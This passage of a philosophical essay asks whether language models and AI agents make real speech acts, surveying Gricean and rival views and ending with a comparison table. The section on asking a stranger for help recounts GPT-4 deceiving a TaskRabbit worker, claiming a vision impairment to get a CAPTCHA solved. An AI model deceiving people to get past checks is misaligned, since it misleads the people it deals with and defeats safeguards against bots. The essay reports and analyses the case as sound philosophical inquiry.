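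This is better evidence than an impression that a chatbot believes things, and it makes Frankish's generous approach more attractive. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about intentions. Even in Werewolf, the belief was about a player's hidden role, not what the player thought. To test similarly for communicative intentions, researchers would have to infer from some of a model's messages what it wanted a reader to believe, and then predict how it would write to a different reader.

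GPT-2 was not among the nine models. The weakest of the nine were the hardest to predict, and even they are much newer than GPT-2, so there is little reason to expect GPT-2 to do well.

### Taking part without answering for it

Leighton thinks that "Do language models speak?" combines several questions. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. The user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologises and describes the town's replica tower with a cowboy hat. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, because the model adjusts to the norms of conversation. Norm-responsibility also requires a speaker to treat a statement as her own commitment, which she has to defend or take back.

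On this account, language models have the first but not the second, so whether they count as speakers depends on what we want to explain. They aren't speakers under Grice's theory, but we don't need the intentions it requires to explain how people use a model's answers to make plans or check facts.

Leighton offers some evidence that models don't take responsibility for what they say. A model may argue for one side of a dilemma and then, after the conversation is reset, for the other, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Smolin and Wilder's results partly support this. When a model reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in its estimates depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. But the strongest models' answers to separate prompts mostly fitted a single belief, so these models are more consistent than Leighton's example suggests. Even so,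 consistency doesn't show that a model takes responsibility for its answers, since a good thermometer is also consistent.

It is less clear whether the gap could ever close. Leighton says better training won't close it, because it marks the difference between a tool and an agent, but also limits the analysis to current designs. Either way, if people treat a norm-sensitive system as a responsible one, the companies behind it may escape blame. Leighton holds developers responsible for how they train a model, deployers for where they use it and users for how far they rely on it, and wants people to verify its output when the stakes are high.

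Another of Leighton's examples suggests a view on which an utterance is whatever its audience can reasonably take it to be. Somebody absentmindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, with no intention of telling anyone. A passer-by reads it, takes it as information about the weather and fetches an umbrella. On this view, both the note and an assistant's answer are reports.

This seems to make reporting too easy, because people have also found messages in tea leaves. Leighton replies that people must be entitled to treat something as a claim about the world, not merely do so. That entitlement requires a practice in which others can challenge the claim or defeat it with evidence, and someone withdraws it if it is false. This is a sensible account of when readers may rely on a text, but it doesn't show that the text's producer has performed an act. Austin thought a warning required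 somebody to give it as well as uptake.

A compromise is to credit models with a lesser kind of speech act. Tiehen counts Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn among the sceptics about AI speech acts, but takes the idea of a "proto-assertion", which resembles an assertion but is somehow less demanding, from Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024). On one account Tiehen suggests, a full assertion requires Gricean intentions towards an audience, whereas a proto-assertion only has to express a belief, which a system might do even if it lacks the concept of belief.

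Smolin and Wilder's results give the idea some content by suggesting that models have something to express. Suppose a model's decisions fit a 25% belief that Eva is the werewolf. If it reports 25%, its report matches the belief it acts on, whereas a report of 90% would not. This is something like the difference between sincerity and insincerity, and it doesn't require assuming that the model is thinking about its reader.

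### Asking a stranger for help

An agent that messages people to get a task done needs more from its readers than a chatbot that answers questions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* discusses an early case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model had access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted by the testers to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

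People set the overall goal, but the plan to deceive the worker emerged along the way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that a model can therefore have something like communicative intentions, in a limited sense. Tiehen is not persuaded, and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued that GPT-4 had acted less independently than popular accounts suggested.

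From Grice's point of view, the request is more interesting than the lie, which attracted the attention, because it depends on the other person recognising what the speaker wants, like Cohen and Perrault's plan for getting John to leave. An agent that chose its words so that people would help because they recognised what it wanted would come close to meeting all three of Grice's clauses.

It is hard to show that an agent chooses its words for that reason. Suppose an agent writes to a colleague, "Could the meeting be on Thursday?", and she answers that Thursday is theoretically possible, mistaking the request for a question. An agent that only imitates office emails might thank her and wait, whereas one that tracks whether she has recognised the request would explain that it is asking her to move the meeting, and would stop writing once she had moved it. One such exchange proves little, because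 people's emails contain many clarifications that an agent could imitate. But if an agent kept finding ways to make its requests understood, with unfamiliar people and in situations unlike its training, imitation would become a less convincing explanation.

A strict follower of Grice can still say that the request belongs to the user who wanted the meeting moved and the agent is only an instrument. This explanation works when the user dictates the message, but less well when the agent invents an excuse that no person had in mind.

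Most of these philosophers were not writing about GPT-2, and none was writing about an agent from late 2026, so the table extends their reasoning to both.

| Position | Does GPT-2 communicate? | Does a 2026 assistant that works as an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiehen | No. It learned only which words go together. | No, though regular lying or threats in pursuit of its goals would count against this verdict. |
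| Gubelmann | No. It has no goals of its own. | No. It pursues goals that came from other people. |
| Montemayor | No. It attends to nothing together with its reader. | Only if working on something with a user amounts to joint attention. |
| Attah | Grice's theory gives no good reason to deny it, but that is not evidence that it does. | The same, with more behaviour that an intention might explain. |
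| Frankish | Probably not, since even generous treatment would find few mental states. | In a limited way, if it wants to give good replies. |
| Leighton | People can draw inferences from its sentences, but it is poor at responding to correction. | It takes part in conversation but bears no responsibility for what it writes. |
| Williams and Bayne, as Tiehen develops their idea | Doubtful, because there is little sign of a stable belief to express. | It may make proto-assertions. |
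| Uptake view | Only where a reader can reasonably rely on its text, which is seldom. | Yes, where people can check its claims and correct them. |
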